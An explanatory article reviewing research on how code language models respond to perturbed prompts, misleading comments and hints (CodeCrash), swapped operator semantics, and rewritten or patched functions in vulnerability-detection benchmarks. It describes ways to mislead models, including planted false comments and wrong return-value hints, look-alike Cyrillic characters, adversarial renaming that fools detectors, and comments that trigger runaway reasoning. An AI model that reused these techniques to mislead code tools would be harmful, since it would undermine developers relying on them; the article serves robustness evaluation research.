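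These drops can't be compared directly with those in *ReCode*, which counts a problem only if the model solves it under every transformation. The figure for a whole family here must be some kind of average over the transformations, because CodeGen-6B-multi's robust pass rate for the syntax family in Java was 28%, although it solved only 7% of problems after dead code was inserted.

Rabbi and colleagues also found that larger models were not reliably more robust. When the function name changed, the drop was larger for CodeGen's 6-billion-parameter version than for its 2-billion-parameter version in Java (68% versus 42%), but smaller in C++ (40% versus 56%). Each figure is based on so few solved problems that differences of this size could partly be noise. They are consistent with *ReCode*'s mixed results on model size. Neither study provides much evidence about the far larger models of 2026.

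Rabbi and colleagues asked Magicoder to repair each altered docstring, then generated code from the repaired version. This helped only slightly with simple changes and sometimes made results worse when the change affected meaning. A likely reason is that a typo usually leaves the intended word recognisable, while a wrong synonym looks like a correct word. If "chain" has replaced "string", the model is unlikely to change it back and may instead rewrite the rest of the sentence to fit.

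### Characters, words or sentences

*ReCode* groups changes into families by where they occur in the prompt. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) also groups them by size, into changes to characters, words, and whole sentences or statements. The study combined *ReCode*'s changes with six from OpenAttack, a toolkit for attacking language models with altered text, and tested six models with at most 8 billion parameters, including CodeLlama and Llama 3.

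Word-level changes reduced performance the most and sentence-level changes the least, while results for character-level changes were mixed. A single wrong word can change what the function has to do, whereas a paraphrased sentence can remain fluent and keep its meaning even though more of the text changes.

Liu and colleagues' check of the altered prompts supports this explanation. They read a sample of about 380 and found that *ReCode*'s changes generally kept the meaning, but OpenAttack's synonyms and character changes sometimes damaged it. Some of the harm from word-level changes may therefore come from prompts that no longer describe the same task. One character attack replaces the Latin letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same, so a person would not notice the change, but the model receives a different character.

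The ranking is only a rough guide, because each level combines different kinds of changes. Liu and colleagues count 11 *ReCode* transformations that work on sentences or statements. These presumably include blank lines, which most models should tolerate, and dead code, which was the most damaging syntax change in the multilingual study. A model can therefore have a good average for the level and still be seriously weak against one change within it.

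### Requests that leave something out

Liu and colleagues give two requests as an example of the same intent in different words: "Generate SQL query for selecting records" and "Craft a database query to fetch entries." The second doesn't mention SQL, and some databases use other query languages. A model that answers it with a query in one of those languages satisfies the request but will fail a test written for SQL.

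A reworded request keeps all the information that determines the correct answer, whereas an under-specified one omits some of it, so several programs are reasonable responses and the tests may accept only one. Changes to docstrings are meant to reword the request without removing information, and *ReCode* also leaves the example calls in the prompt, which often make clear what a garbled sentence means. Developers' requests to an assistant can be both worded differently from a benchmark's instructions and less fully specified.

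Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of fully specified tasks. Developers then write their own short requests for the same tasks, and half of these requests have two equally reasonable readings. If the model picks between the two at random, it will choose the reading the tests were written for in all of the clear requests and half of the ambiguous ones, or 75% of the total. Its success rate falls to 0.75 × 80%, or 60%, even if informal wording causes it no difficulty.

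A third version of each request, written in the developer's informal style but with every detail from the original, would separate the two effects. The difference in scores between the original and this version measures sensitivity to wording, and any further drop on the short request measures the effect of the missing details. Experienced programmers could also attempt the short requests, and if their solutions fail the same tests, the failures are at least partly due to the request.

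The standard test for issue repair deliberately removes much of this ambiguity. SWE-bench contains 2,294 pairs of issue reports and fixes from 12 Python repositories. *UTBoost* (2025), a study of how the benchmark evaluates patches, reports that OpenAI had 93 professional developers check whether the issue descriptions were well specified and the tests appropriate. OpenAI then released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks without these problems. A failed patch on this subset is better evidence of a model's limits, but a high score doesn't show how the model would handle a vague request.

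In a real repository, a short request may still be enough. If the rest of the project uses SQL, an agent that reads the code can work out which kind of query to write, and it would be fair to penalize an agent that doesn't. If neither the request nor the repository makes this clear, the best response may be to ask the developer, but a benchmark that accepts only a finished patch would count that as a failure.

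## Misleading names and comments in code-reasoning tests

In an output-prediction test, a model receives a short function and a call, and has to give the return value without running the code. A complete function called with a given input usually has only one return value, and names and comments don't affect it. If they change the model's answer, the cause can't be a vague request with several reasonable answers. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 language models this way on functions they had made harder to read or filled with false information.

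### One question in several versions

CodeCrash has 1,279 questions, 800 from CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions, and 479 from LiveCodeBench. One LiveCodeBench question asks what the function below, slightly reworded here, returns for the text "0011":

```python
def minimumCost(text):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(text)):
        if text[i] != text[i - 1]:
            total = total + min(i, len(text) - i)
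    return total
```

The loop adds to `total` only where two neighbouring characters differ. In "0011" this happens once, at i = 2, where the loop adds the smaller of 2 and 4 − 2, so the function returns 2. None of the changes below affects that answer.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral names | `minimumCost` becomes `f`, and the variables become `Var_1`, `Var_2` and so on |
| Rewritten conditions | `if text[i] != text[i - 1]:` becomes `if _ := (text[i] != text[i - 1],)[0]:` |
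| Garbage code | Loops that never run and functions that nothing calls |
| False comments | "This function maps any input directly to zero as part of its design." |
| False print statements | `print('This loop merely checks conditions without altering outcomes.')` |
| Wrong hint | A comment after `return total`: "The return value is 3" |

GPT-4o wrote the false comments as generic messages that could apply to almost any function, and Lam and colleagues selected the ones to use. For the hints, GPT-4o changed the correct answer to a plausible wrong one. The print statements change what the program displays but not what it returns, so the correct answer also stays the same here. An answer of 0 would suggest the model had followed the false comment, and an answer of 3 would suggest it had followed the hint.

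The tests used changes chosen in advance, many of them written to mislead, but nobody searched for the messages that would lower a particular model's score the most. The scores are therefore averages over those changes rather than worst cases.

### How much accuracy the models lost

Lam and colleagues report relative drops, so a fall from 60% to 45% counts as a 25% drop. The figures below are averages over the 17 models, first when they had to answer immediately and then when the prompt asked them to work through the program step by step.

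| Change | Immediate answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names, rewritten conditions and garbage code together | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| False print statements | 23.6% | 19.5% |
| Wrong hint | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 23.2% when models answered immediately and 13.8% when they reasoned step by step. These are relative drops, and the 23.2% corresponds to about 13 percentage points. Both figures are weighted averages in which the combined structural changes count for half, so they don't measure the effect of false text alone.

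Little of this is due to chance. The models gave three immediate answers to each question, and in about 96% of cases the three were all correct or all wrong.

Replacing names with neutral ones alone lowered accuracy by 4.0% on CRUXEval and by 14.3% on LiveCodeBench. CRUXEval's functions are already called `f`, so renaming removes less information, while a name like `minimumCost` indicates what the function computes. The two sets also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the models used informative names to help predict outputs.

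Averages over all the models hide large differences between them. These are the relative drops for immediate answers on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Neutral names | False comments | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 9.6% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.4% | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.1% | 41.4% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.7% | 14.7% | 25.7% |

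Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly withstood false comments about what the code does, but lost over 40% of its correct answers when a comment gave a wrong return value. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more vulnerable to false comments about what the code does. A test with only one of these kinds of comment would have ranked the two models very differently depending on which kind it used.

Errors after structural changes don't always come from relying on names. A model can also lose track of the nesting while trying to follow the program. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 correctly identified several pieces of garbage code that could never run, but misjudged where one of them, a loop, ended and assumed that a real statement was inside it.

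Lam and colleagues also used CRUXEval to test whether models could find an input that produces a given output. False comments raised accuracy slightly on this task, by 4.2% on average when models answered immediately. Several inputs usually work, so a model that wrongly dismisses part of the function as irrelevant can still find one. The higher score came from reading less of the program, so it isn't a sign of robustness.

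### Models trained to reason

Lam and colleagues separately tested three models trained to reason at length before answering. All three nearly always predicted the right output on the original LiveCodeBench questions, but a wrong hint affected them very differently.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, wrong hint | Average reasoning tokens, original | Average reasoning tokens, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
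| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 79.3% | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 71.6% | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1,518 | 3,713 |

At high reasoning effort, o3-mini's score on the same questions fell by only 0.2 points when the functions had neutral names, rewritten conditions and garbage code. The model could evidently work out what scrambled programs return, but a single false comment lowered its score by 28 points. Letting it reason for longer made the problem worse.

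QwQ-32B was usually not misled by the hint, but in 4 of the 479 tasks it produced over 32,000 tokens of reasoning. Lam and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and describe one of these runs in detail. The model derived the correct answer, −1, but then referred to a comment giving the answer as 12. It kept re-running the program to find a way to get 12, and eventually wrote "Hmm" thousands of times in a row. These runs are too rare to cause many wrong answers. The larger concern is that someone who can add comments to a codebase could occasionally make a model use far more computation than usual.

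In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same kinds of changes to new questions based on problems from the programming websites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. Performance fell by an average of 14.1% across the 26 models they evaluated. This figure isn't comparable with CodeCrash's 23.2%, because the questions differ and *TREAT* includes many more models trained to reason.

The average decline of 14.1% also combines models with very different abilities, so it is a poor guide to how any one of them behaves. On unmodified code-reasoning questions, GPT-5 scored 97.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.2%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-4o and 28.8% for the smallest Llama model.

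### When the plus sign means minus

CodeCrash changes the text of a program and keeps the correct answer fixed. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, did the reverse in one of their tests: they kept the program and changed the rules of the language, so that the correct answer changed. Their programs are in a small language resembling C, and the prompt includes formal rules for what each symbol does. Here is one of the programs:

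```c
int n;
n = 1;
while (n < 5) {
    if (n > 4) {
        break;
    };
    n = (n + 1);
};
```

Under the usual rules, n ends at 5. Under the swapped rules, `+` means subtraction, `<` means "greater than", and several other operators also trade meanings. The condition `n < 5` then tests whether 1 is greater than 5. It isn't, so the loop never starts and n stays at 1. A model that answers 5 has used the operator meanings it learned in training instead of the rules in the prompt.

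A second variant keeps the usual meanings of the operators and keywords but replaces the symbols themselves with characters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script. The program behaves exactly as before, but the model can't rely on its habits and has to look up what each character does in the rules.

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two formal notations: K, which uses fairly coarse rules, and small-step semantics, which breaks execution into smaller operations. They first checked whether the models could match individual rules to English descriptions, and most scored close to 100%. The table gives the percentage of 162 human-written programs for which each model predicted the correct final values, with K before the slash and small-step after it.

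| Model | Usual meanings | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75 / 77 | 56 / 48 | 3 / 2 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen 32B | 93 / 95 | 72 / 77 | 21 / 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 / 98 | 82 / 86 | 71 / 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 84 / 95 | 41 / 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 79 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 94 / 100 | 97 / 98 |

Both variants require the model to follow the supplied rules, but only the swapped one conflicts with what the model learned in training. The much larger drops in the last column therefore suggest that old associations interfere with new rules. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved the weaker models' results with the usual meanings, but they still scored below 10% with swapped ones.

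The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though. A program written in new symbols still does something familiar, so a model can guess that the unknown character in a loop counter's update probably means plus, while a program with swapped operators computes something no developer would have intended. Part of the gap may therefore come from the programs' unusual behaviour, not just from the symbols' familiar appearance.

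QwQ-32B's results are also evidence that a model can override its habits. It solved 71% of the swapped programs when the rules were in K, so it could apply swapped meanings, whatever the reason it solved only 7% when they were in the other notation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost no accuracy on these programs, which have a median length of 19 lines. It lost much more on randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, where it scored 69% with the usual meanings, but with swapped meanings only 26% in K and 39% in small-step.

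Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in open-source coding models that had to predict a program's exit code. The two papers share several authors, so this result is not independent.

In *Syntax Without Semantics*, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) created PyLang, a small language that no model could have seen in training. When they fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on it, the models quickly learned the syntax but didn't carry over their problem-solving ability. Syntax errors caused most of the failures in Gleam and MoonBit, but the PyLang result suggests that correct syntax would not have been enough.

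The models in these tables date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of their drops is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Even models from the same period differ too much for one model's result to predict another's.

### What a changed answer proves

If a model reliably gives different answers for two versions of a program that differ only in a variable's name, then its answer depends on the name. This is strong evidence of cause and effect because nothing else changed. A name or comment that has this effect is acting as a shortcut.

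A misleading name can change a model's answer even when the model takes into account what the program does. Suppose a model adds up evidence for and against the correct answer. The code contributes +2 and the original name +1, for a total of 3. With a neutral name the total is 2, and the model is still right. With a misleading name that contributes −3, the total is −1 and the answer changes, although the code still contributes +2.

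The CodeCrash results suggest that GPT-4o uses the code itself, not only the comments and other text. Even with false comments, it kept about 70% of its correct answers on LiveCodeBench. Because those comments pointed to wrong answers, it could hardly have done so without using the code.

The example also shows why neutral and misleading changes need separate tests. A neutral name tests whether the model can reason about the code without help from the name, while a misleading one tests whether a false clue can outweigh the other evidence. Gradient-guided renaming searches for misleading names, so its success rates don't measure how much worse a model would do if all the names were uninformative.

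### When relying on a comment is reasonable

Most comments in real code are roughly true, so a reader who gives them some weight often does better than one who ignores them. The right weight depends on how well the reader can work out the answer without them.

Suppose 95% of comments about return values are true, and a model that answers immediately gets 70% of return values right on its own. Assume that the two kinds of error are independent. When the model's own result conflicts with the comment, there are three possibilities:

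- The comment is right and the model is wrong: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285
- The model is right and the comment is wrong: 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035
- Both are wrong, in different ways: at most 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015

The comment is right in about 85% of such conflicts (0.285 / 0.335), so the model should follow it. If the model could work out 99% of return values on its own, the comment would be right in only about 16% of conflicts, and the model should ignore it.

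This fits one of CodeCrash's main results. Step-by-step reasoning makes models better at working out return values, and it cut the average damage from wrong hints from 19.7% to 6.2%. But o3-mini at high reasoning effort lost 28 points to the hints, even though it got every original question right and by this logic should have ignored them.

Lam and colleagues also tested models with an instruction to ignore comments and anything else that isn't code. Without such an instruction, relying on comments can be reasonable because they are usually true. When GPT-4o had to answer immediately, its accuracy with false comments was 45.7% without the instruction and 45.9% with it, compared with 64.5% on the original questions. The instruction helped DeepSeek-V3 more when it reasoned step by step, raising its accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, but this was still ten points below its score on the original questions.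 DeepSeek-V3 could therefore reduce its reliance on comments when told to, but not eliminate it.

It is harder for a model to avoid relying on names when it can't see the whole program. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* that language models usually reason about fragments of code and so have to make assumptions about the rest. If a fragment calls `sort_items` and the function's body is in another file, it is sensible to assume that the function sorts something. CodeCrash's functions are self-contained, which makes errors on them easier to interpret, but the functions are less like files in a large repository as a result.

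### Why natural shift doesn't reveal the cause

CodeGPT's drop in accuracy on new repositories in the *WILDS* benchmark could have come from unfamiliar names, different libraries, a different coding style or tasks rare in the training data. All of these change at once in a new project, so the drop alone can't show which of them caused it.

A controlled change identifies a cause but not how often that cause matters. Developers leave outdated comments in their code, but they rarely write a function with a false comment on nearly every line. The accuracy drop of about 24% that CodeCrash measured with such comments is therefore not an estimate of the drop on an ordinary codebase.

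Researchers could combine the two approaches by taking functions from a new project that a model gets wrong, replacing the project's unusual names with conventional ones, and testing the model again. If most of the errors disappeared, unfamiliar names would be a likely cause of the original drop in performance. If the errors remained, the cause would have to be something else, such as an unfamiliar library.

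### Evidence from inside the models

A misled model's answer alone can't show whether the model failed to work out what the code does or worked it out and then gave a different answer. QwQ-32B's written reasoning shows that the second can happen, since it reached −1 before arguing for 12. For models that answer immediately, researchers have to look at internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes its input.

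The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the program from the model's activations. *Beyond Syntax How Do LLMs Understand Code* used probes on several programming languages and found internal representations of variable declarations and function scope that did not depend on the language. A model can therefore represent some facts about a program's structure separately from the syntax of a particular language.

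A probe may succeed only because the classifier has itself learned to compute the property from simpler information. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics* (2023) introduced a control experiment to separate what the language model represents from what the probe has learned. Its results suggest that a language model trained on programs acquires some ability to interpret their formal semantics, meaning what they do when run.

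Both findings are consistent with models that use both a program's behaviour and surface clues. But a model can contain a representation that doesn't affect its answer. To connect such a representation to the failures in CodeCrash, researchers would have to find where a model represents the return value, check whether a false comment changes that representation, and then alter the representation to see whether the answer changes too.

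### What an unchanged answer proves

Passing an invariance test shows only that the tested change didn't affect the answer. A vulnerability detector that labels every function "safe" passes any such test, because renaming a variable or adding a comment never changes its answer, but if half the functions are vulnerable, it is right only half the time. Similarly, deleting comments before passing code to a model protects it from false comments without making it any better at reading code.

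CodeCrash partly avoids this problem because it counts correct answers, and a model that always gave the same return value would fail nearly every question. But a correct return value can come from faulty reasoning, such as when two mistakes cancel out. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) therefore also considers the reasoning behind a model's prediction. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues) tests whether predictions agree across different programs that do the same thing, and whether models can correctly give the values of variables partway through a run.

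Thimmaiah and colleagues used an even stricter test, requiring the model to list every rule the program used and every intermediate state, in order. With small-step rules and the usual meanings, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the final values correctly for 99% of the human-written programs but gave a perfect record of the run for only 32%. A typical run has about 20 steps, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only 36% of such records without a mistake (0.95^20). The low score therefore doesn't mean that Gemini's correct answers were mostly luck.

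Its score on full records was slightly higher with swapped meanings, at 35%, so misleading symbols don't explain why this task was hard. A model also can't pass the swapped-program test by always giving the same answer, because the meaning changes while the text stays the same. The equivalent test for a vulnerability detector is a pair of nearly identical functions, one with the bug and one with the fix.

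## Vulnerability detectors given rewritten and patched functions

A vulnerability detector should give a function the same label when someone rewrites it without changing its behavior, and a different label when a developer fixes the vulnerability. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested six pre-trained models on both requirements: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBart. Each was fine-tuned to label functions as vulnerable or safe.

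The main dataset, from the CodeXGLUE benchmark, has 26,400 C functions from the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator Qemu. It labels 45.6% of them vulnerable, so accuracy is a reasonable metric. The second dataset, VulDeePecker, has a smaller share of vulnerable code, and Risse and Böhme scored it by F1.

### Rewriting the test set, the training set or both

Risse and Böhme used 11 transformations. Some rename the function or its parameters, reorder the parameters, or add dead code, comments or white space. Others remove all comments, move the body into a separate function, define an extra function and call it, or insert code from the training set as a comment. For each function, the eleventh applies one of the other ten, chosen at random. Risse and Böhme did not search for changes that fool a particular model.

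Their Algorithm 1 compares three kinds of loss. Let S(A, B) be the score of a model trained on A and tested on B, let Tr and Te be the original training and test sets, and let t and u be two different transformations. The losses are

D_test = mean over t of [ S(Tr, Te) − S(Tr, t(Te)) ]

D_same = mean over t of [ S(Tr, Te) − S(t(Tr), t(Te)) ]

D_diff = mean over all pairs t ≠ u of [ S(Tr, Te) − S(t(Tr), u(Te)) ]

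The table gives averages over the six models.

| Dataset | Original score | D_test | D_same | D_diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE (accuracy) | 0.657 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| VulDeePecker (F1) | 0.872 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.059 |

Training on the same transformation as the test set recovered an average of 69.0% of the loss on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker, while training on a different one increased the loss by an average of 30.2% and 77.5%. These percentages are shares of D_test, the loss from rewriting only the test set, calculated for each model and then averaged. UniXcoder, for example, lost 4.3 points of accuracy on CodeXGLUE when only the test set was rewritten, 1.1 points after training on the same transformation and 5.0 after training on a different one. Training on the same transformation therefore recovered 74% of its loss, and training on a different one increased the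 loss by 16%.

In absolute terms, the further drops are only 0.7 points in accuracy and 1.6 points in F1. The 77.5% figure is large partly because some models lost very little to begin with. CoTexT's drop on VulDeePecker more than tripled, but only from 0.006 to 0.020. For GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, training on a different transformation slightly reduced the drop on VulDeePecker.

Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to whichever transformation they trained on. This is supported by the results, since performance recovers when the training and test transformations match but not when they differ. The further loss when they differ is weaker evidence that training on transformed code does harm, because Algorithm 1 transforms every training function instead of adding transformed copies to the originals. Training on t(Tr) and testing on u(Te) therefore creates two differences between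 the training and test code, while training on Tr creates only one. Adding transformed copies might not cause the same loss.

In another experiment, each training function received a random transformation from the first ten, excluding the one used on the test set. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but less than training on the test transformation itself. Several of the transformations are alike, such as the different ways of adding comments, so the model had sometimes trained on one similar to the one left out.

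### What the average drop leaves out

The effect on CodeXGLUE depended heavily on the transformation.

| Change to the test set | Accuracy points lost, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Adding white space, renaming, or removing comments | About 1 or less |
| Reordering the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 |
| Pasting in training code as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |
| Defining an extra function and calling it | 1.8 to 18.1 |

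Adversarial search again had a much larger effect than random rewriting. Random renaming had almost no effect here, but the names that ALERT found by searching changed more than half of CodeBERT's correct vulnerability predictions.

A detector that called every function safe would be right 54.4% of the time, since that is the share of functions labelled safe. The six models averaged 65.7% before rewriting, about 11 points better, so the average loss of 2.5 points removed more than a fifth of their advantage.

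Accuracy can also change little when many verdicts change. Suppose a detector is right about 65 of 100 functions, and rewriting them reverses 10% of its correct verdicts and 10% of its incorrect ones. The detector loses 6.5 correct answers and gains 3.5, so its accuracy falls by three points although ten verdicts have changed.

### A vulnerable function and its patch

For Algorithm 2, Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs from the functions labelled vulnerable in CodeXGLUE. They used each function's recorded commit to retrieve the version that developers wrote to fix it. The dataset has 26,200 functions, half labelled vulnerable and half patched. They trained each model once on the ordinary dataset and once on the pairs, then tested both versions of the model on both kinds of data. The table shows accuracy.

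| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, pairs test | Pairs training, pairs test | Pairs training, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% | 54.6% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% | 57.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% | 57.2% |
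| Average | 65.7% | 43.4% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Models with ordinary training lost 22.3 points when the safe functions in the test set were patched functions, nearly nine times the average loss from rewriting. The vulnerable functions are the same in both test sets, so the safe functions must have caused the drop. Someone who ran only the rewriting test could have concluded that these detectors were fairly reliable.

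An average of 43.4% is worse than guessing, which is odd. If p is the share of pairs where the model gets both functions right and q the share where it gets both wrong, then

accuracy = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

A model that can't tell a function from its patched version gives both the same label and scores 50%. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have got both labels wrong in at least 41% of the pairs, calling the vulnerable version safe and the patched version vulnerable. Reversing all its answers would give 70.6%, well above the best result of any model trained on the pairs. Risse and Böhme do not explain this, and it may reflect a systematic difference between the two halves of the dataset or a problem in the evaluation. The results support the claim that the models couldn't recognise a fix, but they are poor evidence that the models had learned to rate vulnerable code as safer than patched code.

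Training models on pairs raised their average score on new pairs to 59.8%, but they scored only 55.9% on the ordinary test, hardly better than labelling every function safe. Learning about patches did little to help them tell vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones.

### Why each test needs the other

Let g(c) be 1 if function c is vulnerable and 0 if it is safe. A semantics-preserving transformation t doesn't change this label, so g(t(c)) = g(c). A patch reverses it, so g(patch(c)) ≠ g(c). The detector's answer should stay the same in Algorithm 1 and change in Algorithm 2.

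A detector that labels everything safe passes Algorithm 1 but scores only 50% on the pairs. Conversely, a detector that calls a function safe whenever it contains a null-pointer check would do well on pairs in which the patch adds such a check. Only a rewriting test would reveal that an attacker could fool it by inserting a null check on an irrelevant variable.

The two requirements also conflict during training, because patches are often tiny and a model trained to ignore small edits may learn to ignore those that fix a vulnerability. A test could be stricter than either algorithm by rewriting both functions in each pair and counting the pair as correct only if the detector labelled every version correctly.

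### Doubtful labels and missing evidence

Risse and Böhme checked 100 randomly chosen CodeXGLUE functions labeled "vulnerable". They confirmed a vulnerability in 68, found none in 23, and could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. They argue that better labels would change the absolute scores but probably not the comparisons between conditions.

A stricter check in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave much lower figures. Three people examined 50 supposedly vulnerable functions from each of several datasets and confirmed only 24% for CodeXGLUE and 36% for VulnPatchPairs. Part of the difference between these figures is sampling error, because VulnPatchPairs takes its vulnerable functions from CodeXGLUE. In a further 24% of the VulnPatchPairs sample, a security fix had changed the function, but the flaw was spread over several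 functions or the edit only kept the code consistent with a fix elsewhere. Counting those as vulnerable would bring the total to 60%, close to Risse and Böhme's 68%, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as a vulnerable function.

Wrong labels limit the accuracy any detector can reach on the pairs. If a "vulnerable" function was actually safe before the patch, a perfect detector classifies both versions as safe and is marked wrong on one. With 68% of the labels correct, its accuracy would be 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.5, or 84%. With 36% correct, it would be 68%, and the 59.8% average after training on pairs would be much closer to this limit. But mislabelled pairs of this kind pull scores towards 50%, so they can't explain scores below it.

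Even a correct label may be impossible to infer from the function alone. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, give the example of a function that divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero. The function is vulnerable only if a caller can pass in zero, and the callers are elsewhere in the code. The study found that more than 90% of the functions in the most widely used datasets, vulnerable and safe alike, can't be judged without such context. Yet in 88% of the 81 papers it surveyed, models have to judge each function on its own.

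In the same study, a simple classifier that only counted how often each word occurred in a function did about as well on these datasets as the leading detectors. Word counts contain no information about the order of operations, so the datasets must contain shortcuts that predict the label, which could explain the detectors' good scores.

Missing context affects the pair test too. Someone who saw only the old version of the `num_splits` function would have to guess whether its callers already rule out zero, while someone who saw both versions could tell that the one with a check for zero is safer. Asking a model which of two versions contains the flaw would be fairer than asking for a separate verdict on each, but it is further from how people use a detector.

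### PrimeVul and unfamiliar projects

Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset to be closer to real conditions. It has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe C and C++ functions, so about 3% are vulnerable. They labeled a function vulnerable if an official vulnerability description identified it or if it was the only function that the security fix changed. In manual checks, 92% of the labels based on descriptions and 86% of those based on single-function fixes were correct. The test functions come from later dates than the training functions, and none is an exact copy of a training function. In an older dataset, CVEfixes, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training set.

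StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68.26% F1 on the older BigVul dataset and 3.09% on PrimeVul. If PrimeVul's test set has the same share of vulnerable functions as the full dataset, labelling every function vulnerable would score about 5.7%. The model probably labelled nearly every function safe.

The 65-point gap doesn't measure natural distribution shift, because the two tests differ not only in dates but also in label quality, duplicates and possibly the share of vulnerable code. F1 depends strongly on that share. Suppose a detector finds 80% of vulnerabilities and wrongly flags 10% of safe functions. Its F1 is 84% if half the functions are vulnerable and 32% if 3% are. PrimeVul does show that the older score was a very poor predictor of performance on realistic data.

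Ding and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when its false-alarm rate is kept below a limit such as 0.5%. A 0.5% limit would still allow 1,144 false alarms on PrimeVul's safe functions.

PrimeVul also has pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, and the two functions in each pair share at least 80% of their code (*Learning to Focus*, 2025). GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did no better than random guessing on these pairs. This matches the earlier failure on VulnPatchPairs, even though PrimeVul has better labels and GPT-4 is a much larger model, so bad labels alone are unlikely to have caused that failure.

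Another natural test is to run detectors on functions from projects they were not trained on. Risse and Böhme cite two 2023 studies in which detectors performed poorly on such functions. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) also cites one of these studies, which introduced the DiverseVul dataset, as identifying unfamiliar projects as a significant challenge. VulnPatchPairs takes its functions from the same two projects as the ordinary training data, so the models failed on patches even without a change of project. A company that runs a detector on its own code faces both problems.

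### Fine-tuning larger models

The six models in Risse and Böhme's tests are small by current standards. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They merged DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes, and built two datasets that share the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. One adds 19,418 patched versions, and the other adds the same number of unrelated safe functions.

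They fine-tuned each model on each dataset twice, once to give only a verdict and once to write an explanation first. GPT-5.4 wrote the example explanations for training, with access to the correct label, the type of weakness and the developer's commit message. The table shows the share of vulnerable functions that Llama 3.1 8B flagged, followed by the share of safe ones it wrongly flagged. A detector that couldn't tell vulnerable functions from safe ones would flag equal shares of both.

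| Safe functions in training | Safe functions in the test | Verdict only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 85% / 24% | 67% / 30% |
| Unrelated | Patched | 97% / 94% | 69% / 65% |
| Patched | Patched | 78% / 68% | 60% / 54% |

After training with unrelated safe functions, the verdict-only model flagged nearly every patched function. Its F1 was still 72%, but labelling every function vulnerable would give about the same score. Huang and colleagues call this failure the "semantic trap", where the model has learned what vulnerable code tends to look like but not what makes it vulnerable.

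The 94% false-alarm rate may be somewhat inflated. The share of vulnerable functions flagged rose from 85% to 97% between the first two rows. That share depends only on the vulnerable half of a test set, so the two sets must contain different vulnerable functions. Some of those in the second set may have been in the model's training data, in which case their patches would closely resemble code labeled "vulnerable" in that data.

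The last row avoids this problem because Huang and colleagues kept each function and its patch on the same side of the split. After training directly on thousands of patches, the five models had verdict-only accuracies of 55.6% to 58.3% on new functions and patches, close to the score of about 56% from calling everything vulnerable.

As Huang and colleagues report, explanations reduced false alarms on patched code, but the models also missed many more vulnerabilities. In the middle row, the gap between the two shares was three points without explanations and five with them, so Llama mostly flagged less code and got only slightly better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code.

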